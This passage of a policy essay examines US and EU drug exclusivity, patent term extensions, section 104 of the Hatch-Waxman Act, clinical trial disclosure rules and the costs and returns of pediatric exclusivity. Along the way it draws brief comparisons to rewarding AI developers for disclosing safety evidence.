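| Pediatric | 6 months, added to existing protection | Completing the studies in children that the FDA requested in writing | Win approval for a copy until the added months are over |

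These exclusivity periods reward different kinds of evidence. The five-year and twelve-year periods reward trials that a company had to run anyway to get its product approved. The three-year period rewards a trial that shows something new about a familiar drug, and rivals can still copy the older version. Pediatric exclusivity ties the reward most directly to information. The regulator lists in writing the questions it wants answered, and the company earns the six months by doing the studies properly, even if the drug turns out not to work in children.

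Orphan exclusivity blocks even a rival that has paid for its own trials, unless, for instance, the rival's version is clinically superior or the first company cannot supply enough. Congress wanted companies to develop drugs for small groups of patients, and protecting only the data would have left the first company exposed to a competitor willing to repeat the work. Under the other exclusivities, a competitor can still enter the market by running its own trials, at least in theory.

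### How long a patent extension lasts

Patent term extension compensates a company for time, according to a formula in section 156 of the US Patent Act. For a new drug, it works out as follows:

**E = the smallest of (½T + R), 5 and (14 − L)**

E is the extension in years. T is the testing phase, from when the company may begin human trials until it applies for approval. R is the review phase, from the application until the FDA approves the drug. L is the patent life left at approval. Only time after the patent was issued counts toward T and R, and the FDA subtracts any time in which the company failed to work diligently. If 14 − L is zero or less, the company gets no extension.

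Suppose a company receives a patent two years after filing for it. It then tests the drug for six years, and the FDA takes one more year to approve it. Half the testing time plus the full approval time gives an extension of four years, which is within the five-year limit. At approval, nine of the patent's 20 years have passed, so 11 remain. Adding four would protect the drug for 15 years after approval, but the law allows at most 14, so the extension is only three years.

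If the same patent had taken five years to issue instead of two, only eight years would have remained at approval. The company would then have received all four extra years and ended up with 12 years of protection. The 14-year cap shortens the extension for companies whose patents still have many years left. The five-year limit affects companies whose trials took a long time. Ten years of testing and two of review would give seven years under the first part of the formula, but the company would get only five.

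A company can extend only one patent for each approval, and the drug's approval must normally be the first for its active ingredient. Extensions are still common. The US Patent and Trademark Office had listed 1,077 by December 2025. In one count that Morten cites, 319 of the 698 new drugs approved from 2000 to 2018 had received one, and the true share may be a little higher because applications take about three years to process.

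Extensions can also be valuable. Morten cites an estimate that an extension that kept generic versions of Gilead's HIV drug Genvoya and related products off the market from 2022 to 2025 was worth $10 billion in extra profit. Morten had represented a patient group that failed to persuade the patent office to refuse the extension.

The formula doesn't measure how much a company disclosed, so a company that publishes thorough trials gets the same extension as one that keeps trials of the same length secret. It rewards delay, because half of any extra testing time is added back to the patent's life whether or not the testing was worthwhile. Applicants must report facts that count against their right to an extension, but Morten found no sign that the patent office had ever enforced this duty.

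### Europe ties protection to conduct

The European Union distinguishes data protection, its name for data exclusivity, from the market protection that follows, though Americans tend to use one name for both. During market protection, regulators may receive and assess an application for a copy of the medicine, but the copy cannot go on sale. Under the system in force in early December 2026, a new medicine gets eight years of data protection and two of market protection, according to *EU Pharmaceutical Package*, a guide from the law firm CMS. Certain new uses can add another year, so Europeans call the system "8+2+1."

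A reform will soon cut the automatic market protection to one year while keeping the eight years of data protection. Companies can then earn back time, up to a total of 11 years. The European Parliament's *Background note* on the provisional agreement of December 2025 describes the main ways to do so.

A company can gain 12 extra months of exclusivity if its medicine addresses an unmet medical need. A medicine with a new active substance can instead qualify if the company runs comparative clinical trials, conducts trials in several member states, and applies in the EU within 90 days of its first application elsewhere. In *The EU Pharmaceutical Package*, Epping and Steinhart count four categories of product in the draft directive that could earn these 12 months. A company can gain a further year if, during the data protection period, it wins approval for a new use that brings a significant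 clinical benefit over existing treatments.

The requirement to run comparative trials is the most interesting condition for a disclosure bargain. A trial against a placebo can show that a medicine works, but a doctor choosing between two medicines needs to know which works better. Companies have a reason not to find out, since the answer might favor the competitor. The EU will now grant them extra exclusivity partly for taking that risk. The reward also depends on where they run trials and when they apply, but those conditions have other purposes, such as getting medicines to Europeans sooner. A company could therefore run an excellent comparative trial and still miss the reward.

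The reward also looks less generous when compared with the old system, which gave every new medicine ten years of exclusivity. The new system gives nine. A company that meets one set of conditions gets ten, and it can reach 11, the same maximum as before, by adding a valuable new use. Lawmakers have mostly made conditional a year that companies used to receive automatically, which costs patients and health services less than adding a year would.

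Rare-disease medicines get a separate market exclusivity, and under the agreed terms its length depends partly on whether the evidence is new. The usual period is nine years, or 11 for medicines that meet a high unmet need. Medicines approved based on existing published studies get only four, so a company that contributes little new evidence is still rewarded for bringing the product to market, but much less.

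Under the reform, the maker of a priority antimicrobial, a new drug against dangerous resistant infections, can also receive a voucher for 12 more months of data protection. The company can use the voucher on that drug or sell it to another company for a different one. Data protection alone does little for makers of new antibiotics, because doctors try to keep these drugs in reserve and so sales are low. A buyer can use the voucher only in the fifth or sixth year of its product's data protection. It must also show that the product's annual EU sales did not exceed €490 million in any of the first four years. This sales cap, which the Council of the EU (2025) calls a "blockbuster clause," limits what health services pay for the incentive.

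The voucher matters beyond medicine because it rewards work on one product with exclusivity on another. Ordinary exclusivity is nearly worthless to a company whose product has little competition or few customers, but the company could still sell transferable exclusivity. The cost falls on people who buy the second product, who may have no use for the first.

The European Parliament gave the reform its final approval on November 25, 2026. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a children's medicines research network, the EU published the new regulation and directive on December 3. Both enter into force on December 23, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reports that the voucher becomes available earlier, on December 23, although a public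 consultation on how to run it stays open until January 31, 2027. There is no evidence yet on whether the extra year will get companies to run better trials.

### Access, production and publication

Drug companies produce evidence, show it to the regulator and sometimes publish it. These three actions have different causes, and exclusivity does not pay for all of them.

The FDA gets access to trial data because it can refuse approval. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must hand over its trial reports, and the agency can ask for more if they leave something unclear. If Congress abolished every exclusivity in the table, fewer companies might apply, but those that did would still have to show their data.

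Exclusivity mainly encourages companies to produce evidence about their drugs. Trials cost so much that a company might not run them if a rival could immediately use the results to get a copy approved. Companies must produce a minimum amount of evidence to get a drug approved, and rewards such as pediatric exclusivity can encourage them to produce more.

A company can earn five years of exclusivity and a patent extension while outsiders see only a summary of its trials, so these rewards alone don't ensure publication. In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, Morten and Kapczynski (2021) trace the problem to secrecy around the large volume of data that companies submit to the FDA, of which only a comparatively small part becomes public.

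The Alzheimer's drug Leqembi is a recent example. Its maker, Eisai, gave the FDA enough evidence to win approval and has applied to extend a patent on the drug. After reports of deaths that the drug may have caused through brain swelling and bleeding, researchers at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and University College London wanted unpublished safety data. Morten wrote in 2026 that both Eisai and the FDA had so far declined to share it, so independent scientists could not check the conclusions of either.

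Legislators could link the reward to publication. *Regulating secrecy* (2015), an essay on a law blog, suggested pairing disclosure through a regulator with regulatory exclusivity, because what a company tells a regulator is likely to be more useful than what it writes in a patent. Morten proposes, more specifically, requiring a company to publish late-stage safety and effectiveness data to get its patent extended. This would take the company little extra work, since the FDA already has the data in an organized and fairly reliable form. The timing would also help, because by then the trials are over and the company knows much more than when it filed the patent.

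The US has no approval requirement for AI models, so no regulator there can demand evidence from developers as the FDA does from drug companies. Developers already produce a good deal of evidence for their own purposes, so an incentive for them would mainly have to reward giving evaluators access to it. Drug exclusivity has never had to reward access, because the FDA can require it.

### Whether exclusivity makes secrecy unnecessary

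Trade secrecy and data exclusivity can both stop a rival from using a company's trials to sell a copy of its drug. Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *Data Secrecy in the Age of Regulatory Exclusivity* (2011) that a company with exclusivity needs secrecy much less.

Before 1984, keeping full trial reports confidential protected a drug company's investment, because a rival that obtained them might have submitted them to support its own application. The Hatch-Waxman Act replaced this protection with a rule about when the FDA may let a generic company rely on the original trials. While exclusivity lasts, the generic company cannot rely on the data even if it is public. Once exclusivity and any patents have expired, it can rely on the FDA's findings even if the data is still secret. Being able to read the reports therefore makes little difference to the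 generic company at either stage.

The argument is strong against the fear of generic copies in the United States but weaker against other losses. Data exclusivity does not stop a company developing a different drug for the same disease from learning from a rival's failed trials and choosing a better dose or group of patients. A copycat might also use the published reports in a country that offers no data exclusivity. Publication also lets critics and injured patients find problems, which may be good for the public but gives the company another reason to object.

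AI developers would have similar concerns, some of them more serious. Exclusivity works for drug data because a rival needs the regulator's permission to benefit from the data. A rival that learned a better training method could use it immediately, without permission. Eisenberg's reasoning therefore supports publishing safety test results, which are less useful to a rival, much more strongly than it supports publishing training methods.

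### Whether exclusivity is a reward at all

Data exclusivity was contentious enough in 2015 to be described as the last obstacle in negotiations over the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. Critics usually treat it as a gift to drug companies, which use the exclusivity period to charge higher prices. *Erika Lietzan on myths of data* (2015), a post on the law blog Written Description, reports that Lietzan rejects this view and sees exclusivity as a time when "all firms are subject to the same rules governing market entry."

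On Lietzan's view, the basic rule is that anyone who wants to sell a medicine must prove that it is safe and effective. The first company does this with a full application. For the next five years, a second company may also enter with a full application of its own. After that, Congress lets followers rely on a conclusion that another company paid for, a shortcut the first company never had. Lietzan therefore sees the five years as a wait before competitors receive a special privilege, rather than as a special privilege for the first company.

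How convincing this is depends on what the FDA would do without exclusivity. If it would ignore earlier trials and make every company start again, then the shortcut is the privilege, and Lietzan is right. But once the FDA has approved the original drug, it knows the drug works. If it would otherwise act on that knowledge, exclusivity stops it from doing so for five years, and patients pay more in the meantime. Repeating the trials would also be wasteful, and giving some patients a placebo when a proven drug exists would be hard to justify.

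The defense explains why data exclusivity seems fairer to many people than a patent, which can stop even a rival that did all its own work. Data exclusivity stops only rivals that want to use someone else's work. The defense does not fit the orphan drug rule, which keeps out even a company that ran its own trials.

Lietzan's account makes it harder to justify requiring disclosure in exchange for exclusivity. If a waiting period merely treats all companies equally, the first company has received no favor, so the public has no obvious claim to its data in return. That claim is much easier to argue for if exclusivity is a benefit that the public pays for through higher prices. Congress can make publication a condition of exclusivity under either account, but under Lietzan's it would probably have to offer the company something extra.

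## Whether the public got the drug data it was promised

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gave drug companies longer patents and new exclusivities. In return, Section 104 requires the FDA to release the unpublished safety and effectiveness data in a drug's application once generic competition becomes possible, "unless extraordinary circumstances are shown." The section is still law, but the FDA finds extraordinary circumstances for nearly every drug and withholds most of the data.

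Any of six events can trigger the release. One is the approval of the first generic version or, if no company has applied to make one, the date the FDA could have approved one. A company could therefore keep its data secret for as long as it had the market to itself. The section also covers release only when someone requests the data.

### How section 104 got into the Act

Senator Orrin Hatch described the Act as a deal between two industries that would give the public "cheaper drugs today and better drugs tomorrow," but he did not mention data. According to Morten, section 104 came from the Act's other sponsor, Representative Henry Waxman, who had apparently developed it with Public Citizen and other advocates of open data. A broader disclosure bill had failed in Congress in 1978.

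Public Citizen, a consumer group, anticipated Eisenberg's argument by telling Congress that the data had no commercial value once the FDA had approved a drug. The group had sued to get some of the FDA's files and said that independent study of such data could reveal dangers that the manufacturer and the FDA had missed. It wanted the FDA to release the data as soon as the agency approved a drug, but Congress chose the later date.

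Executives from Johnson & Johnson, American Home Products and Hoffmann-La Roche objected even to that. They acknowledged that the data would be released only after competition had begun in the United States, but warned that foreign competitors could still use it, for instance to win approval in their own countries.

Waxman's side said little in reply. James O'Reilly, a lawyer for the drug industry, wrote in 1985 that supporters of disclosure had "acted quietly" and buried the provision among more controversial ones. This probably helped the provision pass, but it also let opponents do most of the talking about what it meant.

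### How the exception came to cover nearly every drug

The words "extraordinary circumstances" came from the FDA's rules. Hatch and other supporters of secrecy left section 104 alone but filled the congressional record with statements that the exception would apply to essentially every drug. The FDA's commissioner and its chief counsel, Thomas Scarlett, backed them in testimony and letters. But Scarlett told a trade newsletter that the chance of foreign competitors using the data might well not count as extraordinary.

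Waxman gave vague explanations while the bill was under debate, perhaps because a clear one would have lost votes. In October 1984, after both houses had passed the Act, he said that section 104 created "a strong presumption" in favor of release. The FDA adopted Hatch's reading anyway. That reading is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "extraordinary." Morten thinks it would be more vulnerable in court today, because judges now give more weight to a statute's text and less to what legislators or agencies said about it.

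Morten finds no sign of a conspiracy and mainly blames the FDA's reluctance to take on more work. The agency received more than 39,000 requests for documents in 1983, and opponents of section 104 argued that the FDA would have to take scientists away from reviewing new drugs to prepare the data. In 2010, an FDA task force admitted that the section had been difficult to implement.

The FDA had other reasons to prefer secrecy. A company might sue over a release, and the data might show that the agency had approved a drug on weak evidence. Section 104 gave the FDA all the work and most of the risk of releasing the data, but no penalty for failing to do so. The companies also wanted the data kept secret, though they might have pushed the agency to release it if their exclusivity had depended on the release.

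The FDA now publishes summaries of the data, along with its own analysis, soon after it approves a new drug, as a 2007 law requires. Researchers who want more usually have to file a freedom-of-information request and may have to go to court.

### A duty that has never cost anyone an extension

The Hatch-Waxman Act also lets the patent office decide what companies must disclose when they apply for a patent term extension. The office could have asked for trial results, but it asks only about eligibility. It can refuse an applicant who withholds facts in bad faith or through gross negligence.

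It has apparently never done so. Lietzan identified 122 drugs that failed to get an extension, all for other reasons. The public would not have learned much about the drugs from stricter enforcement anyway. Novo Nordisk, for example, received 1,040 extra days on a patent for the diabetes drug Ozempic. The company's application describes over several pages which tests it ran and when it sent data to the FDA, but does not give the results.

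### Making the extension depend on publication

Morten would have the FDA publish three kinds of document from a drug's file on the day its patent extension takes effect:

- The clinical overview is the company's own critical assessment of its evidence, including any safety problems and how it dealt with them.
- The clinical summary gives the results of all the trials without commentary.
- The clinical study reports describe each trial in detail, including whether it met the goals set in advance.

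Each study report would come with the trial's protocol and its statistical analysis plan, which set out how the researchers meant to run the trial and interpret the results. A reader could then notice if the company had changed its measure of success after seeing the data. Individual patients' records would stay private.

Patent extensions usually take effect two or three years after approval. If the extended patent lasts the full 14 years the law allows, the public would see the data at least 11 years before that patent expires. Brand-name companies might prefer to wait for the first generic, as section 104 allows. Morten sees no need to wait, because the patent and regulatory exclusivity would still keep generic copies off the market.

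Disclosure is also less likely to help companies get copies approved abroad than people have long feared. Many important foreign regulators, including those of China and India, do not rely on this kind of summary data to approve generics. The FDA could also mark the documents and require readers to promise not to use them to seek approval abroad. European and Canadian regulators do both, and Morten knows of no company that has tried to use their documents for this.

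Study reports sometimes contain real trade secrets, such as a new laboratory test or a faster trial design. Companies could ask to black these out, but they could not remove results just because publishing them would hurt sales. Morten argues that a company has no legitimate interest in profits that depend on hiding a drug's faults. Companies might also claim that publication takes their property without compensation, though their choice to apply for the extension would weaken that claim.

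A more serious weakness is that a company could give up the extension and keep its data secret, and the companies with the most damaging data would have the most reason to do so. Many extensions are so valuable that probably few companies would refuse them, but a company whose drug faced little generic competition might. The proposal also would not cover drugs that get no extension, which made up more than half of those approved from 2000 to 2018. Doctors would still prescribe a new drug for two or three years before they could read the reports.

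Morten would still like the FDA to release data on every drug at approval or soon after, but came to believe, after private talks with the agency's leaders, that fear of lawsuits would prevent this. The patent office might be able to adopt the narrower plan by changing its own rules, but Congress could do so more securely. Morten urges Congress to fund the staff and to require both the agencies and the companies to publish.

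### What happened when Congress simply required results

Since 2007, US law has also required many trial sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The sponsor may be a company, a university or a government body. The results are generally due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, and according to the National Law Review, they must be posted whether or not the product is ever approved. Otherwise, a company could drop a failed drug without telling anyone what went wrong.

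Most sponsors eventually report their results. By February 2024, results were available for 77.4% of the 20,855 trials that the law covered, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to be covered. The two figures may use different definitions of a covered trial, so they don't prove that reporting got worse. Many results are also late. Morten and two colleagues wrote in 2021 that about 60% of trials missed the deadline.

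The FDA can penalize a sponsor that does not report. According to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement, the agency first sends a pre-notice, a warning that gives the sponsor a chance to fix the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, seek a fine, or both. The law allows a fine of up to $10,000, and then up to $10,000 a day if the violation continues more than 30 days after notice. These amounts rise with inflation.

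The agency has seldom gone beyond the first step, sending 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). On March 30, 2026, the FDA contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not cleared a quality check. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said that "far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results," but the agency asked only for voluntary compliance. In October, it sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

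Tougher enforcement would probably help. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, found in *Analyzing delays and enforcement challenges in FDA clinical trial reporting oversight* that pre-notices improved compliance and that formal notices got results posted faster. It also questioned the FDA's priorities, since one of the few formal notices concerned a trial that included treatment for the skin condition rosacea.

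Government bodies have broken the rule as well. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that NIH had not ensured timely reporting for roughly half of the trials it funded in 2019 and 2020. NIH's own scientists oversaw many of these trials. The Scientist's *NIH fails to enforce rules for reporting clinical trial results* adds that the agency let some researchers who had not met the requirements start new trials. NIH could have withheld money from the researchers it funds, but it did not apply that penalty.

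In January 2024, the HHS Office of Inspector General turned to the FDA with an audit of whether the agency notified sponsors who failed to report. The office expected to finish in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, but its project page, *Food and Drug Administration’s Oversight of the Submission of Applicable Clinical Trial* (2024), lists the audit as in progress.

Companies seem to do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Study*, a news item from a society for regulatory professionals, describes research on drugs that the agency approved while assigning further studies. Companies had completed the required or promised work for nearly nine in ten of the drugs, and most of the results were public. Part of the difference may be that these companies had a product on the market and a regulator waiting for a specific answer, while the sponsor of an abandoned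 drug has neither.

### Regulators that publish from their own files

The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada publish the same documents Morten wants from the FDA. After deciding on an application, they post the clinical overview, clinical summary, study reports, protocols and analysis plans. ClinicalTrials.gov offers only a summary of results, so outside researchers can check much more with the European and Canadian files.

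Both regulators remove details that could identify patients. The EMA lets a company black out commercial information only if that information has "innovative features," such as a new way to measure a biological marker, so a company cannot black out ordinary results. Readers must agree to use the documents only for noncommercial purposes.

Two drug companies sued to stop the EMA from releasing redacted study reports. In the case brought by PTC Therapeutics, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the agency in January 2020. It held that the EMA had broad discretion to release the reports and that the company had not shown specifically how release would undermine its legitimate interests, so a company cannot keep a whole report secret just by calling it confidential. Section 104 was similarly supposed to make release the rule and secrecy an exception that had to be justified. But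 the FDA's leaders helped widen that exception before the law was signed, whereas the EMA defended its right to publish in court.

The European Medicines Agency suspended most publication of drug data in 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam after Brexit, and did not resume it more widely until 2023. Neither regulator's collection is complete, and a drug sold only in the United States may not appear in either.

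European sponsors also have to post summary results themselves, and they too are often late. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026), a brief news item on the EMA's plans for tougher enforcement, reports that only 48% of results appear within the legal deadline. Companies can delay their own postings more easily than they can delay publication by a regulator that already has the file.

### What the data changed, and what stayed closed

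The flu drug Tamiflu is the best-known case in which study reports changed medical opinion. Governments had stockpiled it for a pandemic, and the medical journal BMJ campaigned for the release of the drug's full trial data. Researchers who analyzed the reports argued in 2014 that Tamiflu did not meaningfully reduce hospital admissions or complications, or stop the flu from spreading, which would mean the stockpiles were poor value. Morten credits the released data with changing how doctors use flu medicines.

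Researchers also used Canadian files to show that Health Canada approved the opioid OxyContin in 1996 without properly assessing the risk of misuse and addiction. Their paper appeared in 2022, long after the harm was done, but it could still inform how regulators treat future addictive painkillers. Morten says such work has helped persuade regulators to examine new drugs more carefully for addictive potential.

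An advocate of disclosure is likely to pick striking cases, so these cases don't show how often published reports change anything. In a more systematic 2025 review, Aronson and Onakpoya found that study reports often show smaller benefits and greater harms than medical journals do. Doctors who rely on journals alone may therefore be too optimistic about many drugs.

Eteplirsen, sold as Exondys 51, shows how hard it can be to get such data in the United States. It treats a rare and devastating form of muscular dystrophy and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The FDA approved it in 2016, although, according to Morten, no successful trial has ever shown a measurable benefit. The official who made the decision said at the time that the manufacturer, Sarepta, would probably go bankrupt without the approval. Two senior FDA scientists left the agency afterward, and European regulators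 later rejected the drug.

Charles Seife, a science journalist, spent years trying to get the data behind the approval. Morten, who helped represent Seife, reports that the case went to a federal appeals court and yielded only part of what Seife had requested. In 2025, the inspector general concluded that the approval had departed from the FDA's recommended practices. The patent office had extended a patent on the drug by about three and a half years. Under Morten's plan, Sarepta would have had to choose between the patent extension and keeping its study reports secret.

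In 2025, the FDA began publishing complete response letters, in which it tells a company why it will not approve an application as it stands. That September, it released 89 previously unpublished letters and promised to post new ones promptly. Investors, doctors and rival researchers can read the FDA's objections in these letters instead of relying on the company's account. However, the letters only summarize the data, so outsiders can't use them to redo the analysis. Because the FDA adopted the practice voluntarily, a later commissioner could presumably end it.

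### Why some disclosure rules worked

| Rule | When disclosure is due | Who has to act | What happens if nobody does | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 104 | When a generic is or could be approved, if someone asks | The FDA | Nothing, unless a requester sues | Very little |
| Patent extension duty | During the application | The company | Possible refusal, apparently never used | No trial results |
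| ClinicalTrials.gov | Usually one year after a trial's primary completion date | The trial's sponsor | Warnings, a few formal notices, possible fines | Summary results for roughly 70–77% of covered trials, often late |
| EMA and Health Canada | After the regulator's decision | The regulator, using files it already holds | Publication stalls, as it did in Europe from 2018 | Detailed reports with limited redactions |

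A clear deadline seems to help a great deal. Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov reporting has been very weak, yet most sponsors have posted results, perhaps because anyone can look up a trial and see that it is overdue. Section 104 also had a trigger, but its broad exception meant the FDA never had to treat any drug's data as late.

The most detailed disclosure came from regulators that published documents they already had, leaving companies little to do except propose redactions. This works only if the regulator accepts publication as part of its job and has enough staff for it. Opponents of section 104 warned in 1984 that the work would strain the FDA, and the EMA largely stopped publishing while it prepared to relocate.

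Penalties matter most when the company has to hand over the information itself. The small fines available for missing trial results might not worry a large drug company even if the FDA imposed them regularly, but losing a patent extension worth billions of dollars would. Morten's plan uses that threat without requiring the FDA to prove a violation, since a company that refused publication would not get the extension.

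No US regulator has a file on AI models that it could publish, so a disclosure rule for developers would start out more like ClinicalTrials.gov than the European system. Developers would have to hand over the evidence themselves, and paying a reward only after it arrived would give them more reason to do so.

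## What extra exclusivity bought and what it cost

Pediatric exclusivity gives a company six extra months of market exclusivity for completing the studies in children that the FDA requested. It comes closer than any other drug reward to simply paying for information, so its record is the best guide to what that costs.

### How the pediatric bargain works

Doctors used to prescribe many adult medicines to children with little evidence about the right dose. Only about a quarter of the drugs sold in the United States had enough data on children to support official labeling (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007, *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*). In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data on children, but few did.

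The bargain starts with a written request, in which the FDA specifies the condition to study, the number of studies, the number of children to enroll and the trial design. Companies can decline a request, but they usually propose it themselves. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that of the 394 requests the FDA had issued by August 2010, 320 followed a company's proposal.

If the company accepts the FDA's request, it runs the studies and submits the reports, and the FDA checks them against the request. If they match, the agency adds six months to the company's existing protection for the drug's active ingredient. The extra time also covers the adult versions, which usually bring in most of the money. The company must describe the findings on the label, whether good, bad or inconclusive.

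The running total in FDA's *Pediatric Exclusivity Granted* stands at 345 awards covering 327 drugs.

### What the public learned

Li and colleagues looked at the 59 drugs for which companies submitted pediatric data from 2002 to 2004. The companies had run 137 trials with almost 23,000 children. The results changed the labels of 20 of the drugs in important ways. Twelve gained a statement that the drug had not worked in children, nine gained new safety information and five gained new doses, with some labels changing in more than one way. Studies done for exclusivity also supplied most of the data behind a warning that certain antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thinking in young people.

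A company would have had little reason to look for these results if the FDA had rewarded only favorable ones. KEI (2023), a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, calls the program an unusual incentive because it rewards companies regardless of the outcome. KEI criticizes the program's cost, but this feature is probably the program's greatest strength as a way of getting evidence.

The program was much less successful at getting full results to doctors. Congress had rewarded companies for the studies and the label changes but left publication in journals up to them. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues at Duke University examined 253 trials from 1998 to 2004, before the law required companies to post summary results. Only 45% had appeared in journals, according to HealthDay's *Program Does Encourage Pediatric Drug Studies*, and trials that led to favorable label changes were more likely to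 be published. The studies had led to key label changes for 100 drugs, but journals had published only 37 of those studies (Duke Health, 2006). In a later review, Benjamin's team found 33 products with new pediatric safety information on their labels. HealthDay reports that the studies behind only 16 of them had been published, and that seven of those articles did not highlight the FDA's reviews and the label changes.

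### The reward beside a requirement

A 2003 law that requires companies to test many new drugs in children, and offers them nothing in return, has led to more label changes than the exclusivity reward has. FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) counts 1,313 pediatric label changes from 1998 to 2024. The requirement alone accounted for 838 (64%), the reward alone for 261 (20%), and the two together for 132 (10%). The rest came from an earlier FDA rule and from studies of off-patent drugs under a government program. One drug can have several label changes, so these figures are not counts of drugs.

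At FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), Dionna Green, director of the agency's Office of Pediatric Therapeutics, concluded that the requirement drives pediatric drug development much more than the incentive does. That seems right for the volume of development, but the incentive can cover questions that the requirement cannot. The FDA can require studies only of the condition for which a company wants to sell the drug to adults, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt. It can ask about other childhood diseases, including rare ones, in a written request.

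Companies are also slow to deliver what the law requires. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* examined new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of the 117 drugs whose required pediatric studies were due by the end of 2024, only 64 (54.7%) had new pediatric information on their labels by then. Label additions took 5.6 years on average, but 8.3 years when they said the drug had not proved safe and effective in children.

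The reward does not seem to make companies hurry either. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) covers four drugs that earned the six extra months, all more than 11 years after their first approval. The extra time is added to the end of a drug's protection, so a company receives nothing more for finishing early.

The European Union combines the two approaches. A company must agree on a plan for studying its drug in children. It gets a six-month extension if it carries out the plan, gets the drug authorized in every member state and includes the results in the product information. *Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006 on medicinal products for paediatric use* describes this as a reward for complying with a requirement. Like the American reward, the extension does not depend on the drug working in children.

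### What six months are worth

Li and colleagues chose nine of the 59 drugs, one from each area of medicine, and estimated what each company spent and gained. They worked out trial costs from the final study reports and industry price databases, and took sales from market audits. The median cost of answering a written request was $12.3 million, and the median net gain was $134 million. The table shows six of the nine drugs. Costs are before tax, gains are after tax, and both are in millions of 2005 dollars.

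| Condition studied | Cost of trials | Net gain from 6 months | Net gain from 3 months | What the label said afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial infection | 18.9 | −8.9 | −11.1 | Approved from three months of age; not recommended for meningitis |
| High blood pressure | 14.8 | 40.9 | 15.3 | New dosing information |
| Attention deficit disorder | 43.1 | 69.6 | 19.7 | Higher doses brought no extra benefit |
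| Brittle bone disease | 11.1 | 207.8 | 100.0 | No change in pain or fractures |
| Depression and anxiety | 49.6 | 242.4 | 103.8 | Not shown to work; warning about suicidal thoughts |
| Acid reflux | 9.9 | 507.9 | 250.5 | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |

The maker of the antibiotic spent almost twice as much on trials as the maker of the reflux drug and lost money. The reflux drug's maker gained more than $500 million because its drug had sales of about $4 billion a year, compared with less than $50 million for the antibiotic. The reward does not depend on what the trials cost or how useful their results were.

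The assumptions Li and colleagues used show how closely the reward follows sales:

**V = S × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × ½ ≈ 0.16 × S**

V is the value to the company of six months of extra exclusivity, and S is the drug's annual sales. The company keeps 90% of sales after discounts, half of that after the costs of making and selling the drug, and 70% of the remainder after tax. The final ½ converts the annual figure to six months. Li and colleagues then reduced the result by 8% for each year the company had to wait for the money.

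Ignoring the wait for the payoff, a company with the median after-tax trial cost of $10.4 million breaks even if its drug sells about $66 million a year. Median sales among the 59 drugs were $181 million, which makes six months of extra exclusivity worth about $28.5 million, a good but hardly scandalous return. Five of the nine drugs in the detailed sample sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22% of the full group, so the sample's median gain of $134 million overstates how generous the program was.

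The estimates are probably also too high because Li and colleagues counted all of a drug's sales during the six months as a gain, even though some patients would have stayed with the brand after generics arrived. They also left out the costs of animal studies, of filing with the FDA and of making syrups or chewable tablets for children. Correcting for these could turn a small gain into a loss, but the return on the reflux drug would still far exceed its cost.

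Later studies used different methods and still found large returns. Michael Sinha and colleagues examined 54 drugs that earned pediatric exclusivity from 2007 to 2012. RAPS reports that the median net return was $176 million, or 680% of the cost. Sarpatwari and colleagues studied four cancer drugs, assuming that generics would take 55% of the market in the first six months and counting only those sales. Trials cost an average of $39 million per drug, including the cost of capital, and exclusivity brought in an average of $309 million, with a range of $42 million to $741 million. These are revenues, so profits would be lower, and the lowest-earning drug may have barely covered its costs. Only one of the four drugs gained an approved use in children. A nonprofit network supported by the National Cancer Institute led nine of the 12 trials, though the manufacturers paid it for the work.

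Patients, insurers and public health programs pay for the extra exclusivity through higher prices. The consulting firm McKinsey, in *Do incentives drive pediatric research*, estimated that the six-month extensions had brought companies $71 billion in extra revenue from 1997 to about 2012, mostly from best-selling drugs. The systematic review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines* describes a study of six-month extensions for three classes of drugs. The extensions cost Utah's Medicaid program, which covers people on low incomes, $2.2 million over 18 months, or a projected $430 million nationally.

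### Five more years for antibiotics

Congress tried a much longer reward in the GAIN Act of 2012, which gives new drugs against serious bacterial and fungal infections five extra years of exclusivity. Large companies had been closing their antibiotic programs because of low sales.

Kong and Zhao (2025), in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimated the Act's effect by subtracting the change in activity among antiviral drugs and vaccines, which did not qualify, from the change among drugs that did. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found nearly 50% more patents, 33% more preclinical studies after a delay, and about 85% more starts of phase 3 trials (large, late-stage trials) among drugs already in human testing. The effect was larger for drugs with older patents, which had the most to gain from exclusivity that runs from approval.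 This makes it more likely that the Act caused the increase.

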